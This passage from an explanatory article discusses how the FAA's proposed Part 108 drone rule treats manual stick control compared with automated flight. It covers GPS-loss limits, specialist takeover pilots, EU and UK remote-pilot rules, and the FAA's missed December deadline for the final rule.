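Developers of crewed aircraft are changing what the stick does. The Air Current describes controls that let the pilot command a climb, turn or change of speed while the automation decides how to carry it out. Most companies developing these controls have kept something that looks like an ordinary stick. One of the developers, Skyryse, is fitting a helicopter with a single stick and touchscreens. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Special Conditions For Skyryse Fly-By-Wire R66* reports that the FAA wants the helicopter's pilots to get a clear indication when it nears the limits of its control, because they will no longer feel this through a mechanical linkage. These pilots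 sit in the aircraft and have no link delay, so the helicopter is not evidence about remote flying, but it does show that a stick can send the same high-level commands as a button.

Part 108 would nevertheless exclude controls based on their shape. Suppose one drone has a stick that commands up to 2 metres per second in any direction and stops the drone when released. Another has four arrow buttons that do the same. The drones would carry equal risks, but the proposal would rule out the first and might allow the second. A separate FAA framework for aircraft automation is more sensible on this point. It classifies specific tasks as automated, rather than whole aircraft, and varies the approval criteria by task. A similar drone rule would depend on whether the pilot or the autopilot corrects for the wind, and over what delay. It would exclude Stabilized mode on a slow link without excluding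 Position mode on a fast one.

Filtered sticks have a weakness when GPS is lost, which is the case Pilot Institute worries about most. The drone may be unable to locate the fence or the wall, so the limits stop protecting it just when the pilot takes over. A second source of position, such as a downward-facing camera, would restore the limits. It would also let the drone hover by itself, so the pilot might not need the sticks. For this failure, spending on the extra sensor would probably help more than spending on manual flying skills.

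A company could also keep a specialist pilot who takes over from any of its coordinators. Suppose it has 100 drones that each make three flights an hour, with 20 coordinators supervising five each. At the rates in the first row of the table, the company would have 110 takeovers in 100,000 flights, or about one every three hours. One specialist handling all of them would get regular practice, whereas coordinators handling their own would each fly by hand about once in 60 hours of duty.

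The specialist might need 20 or 30 seconds to get ready, so the arrangement suits a drone that can hover while it waits, such as one that has stopped beside a wire it cannot identify. It would not help a drone that was already falling. Under the current proposal, the specialist could not have a joystick either. That seems a mistake, because manual control is most justified when a trained person has a good link and time to think.

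### European and UK rules

European law allows for both kinds of control. The EU's basic aviation regulation of 2018 defines a remote pilot as someone who either operates the flight controls manually or, when the drone flies automatically, monitors its course and can change it at any time. A person with only "hold" and "divert" buttons could meet that definition. The EU's 2019 drone rules use the term "autonomous operation" only for flights in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. The UK kept these definitions when it left the EU.

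Operators in both places usually need an authorisation for BVLOS flights, based on a risk assessment. An operator can therefore make a case for hand-flying on a particular link at a particular site, which a US company could not do under Part 108. This approach requires more paperwork, and the FAA is trying to move away from case-by-case waivers.

The EU also has a standard scenario for flights over ground that the operator controls, and operators need only submit a declaration to use it. If no observer is watching the airspace, the drone may fly up to a kilometre from the pilot but must follow a pre-programmed route whenever the pilot cannot see it. Here European regulators agree with the FAA that automation should normally fly the drone when it is out of sight. Unlike the FAA, they require a remote pilot who can step in, but they do not prescribe buttons for doing so.

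### Where the US rule stands

Congress gave the FAA 16 months from publication of the proposal to issue a final rule. Ryan reports that the deadline passed on Monday 7 December (*FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). The rule had been with the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs since 10 July and was still there on the morning of 8 December. AUVSI, an industry association, called for the rule to be published immediately, while AOPA, which represents private pilots, had asked for another round of proposals first.

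The final rule may treat manual control differently. The FAA received more than a million comments, and it has dropped unpopular requirements before, including one that would have made drones report their identity over the internet. It reopened the comment period in January 2026, but only on rights of way and on devices that make aircraft visible to one another, so the reopening doesn't indicate what the FAA will decide about manual control. Until a final rule takes effect, companies can still apply for a Part 107 waiver to fly a drone manually beyond the pilot's sight. DJI says approval can take up to 90 days.
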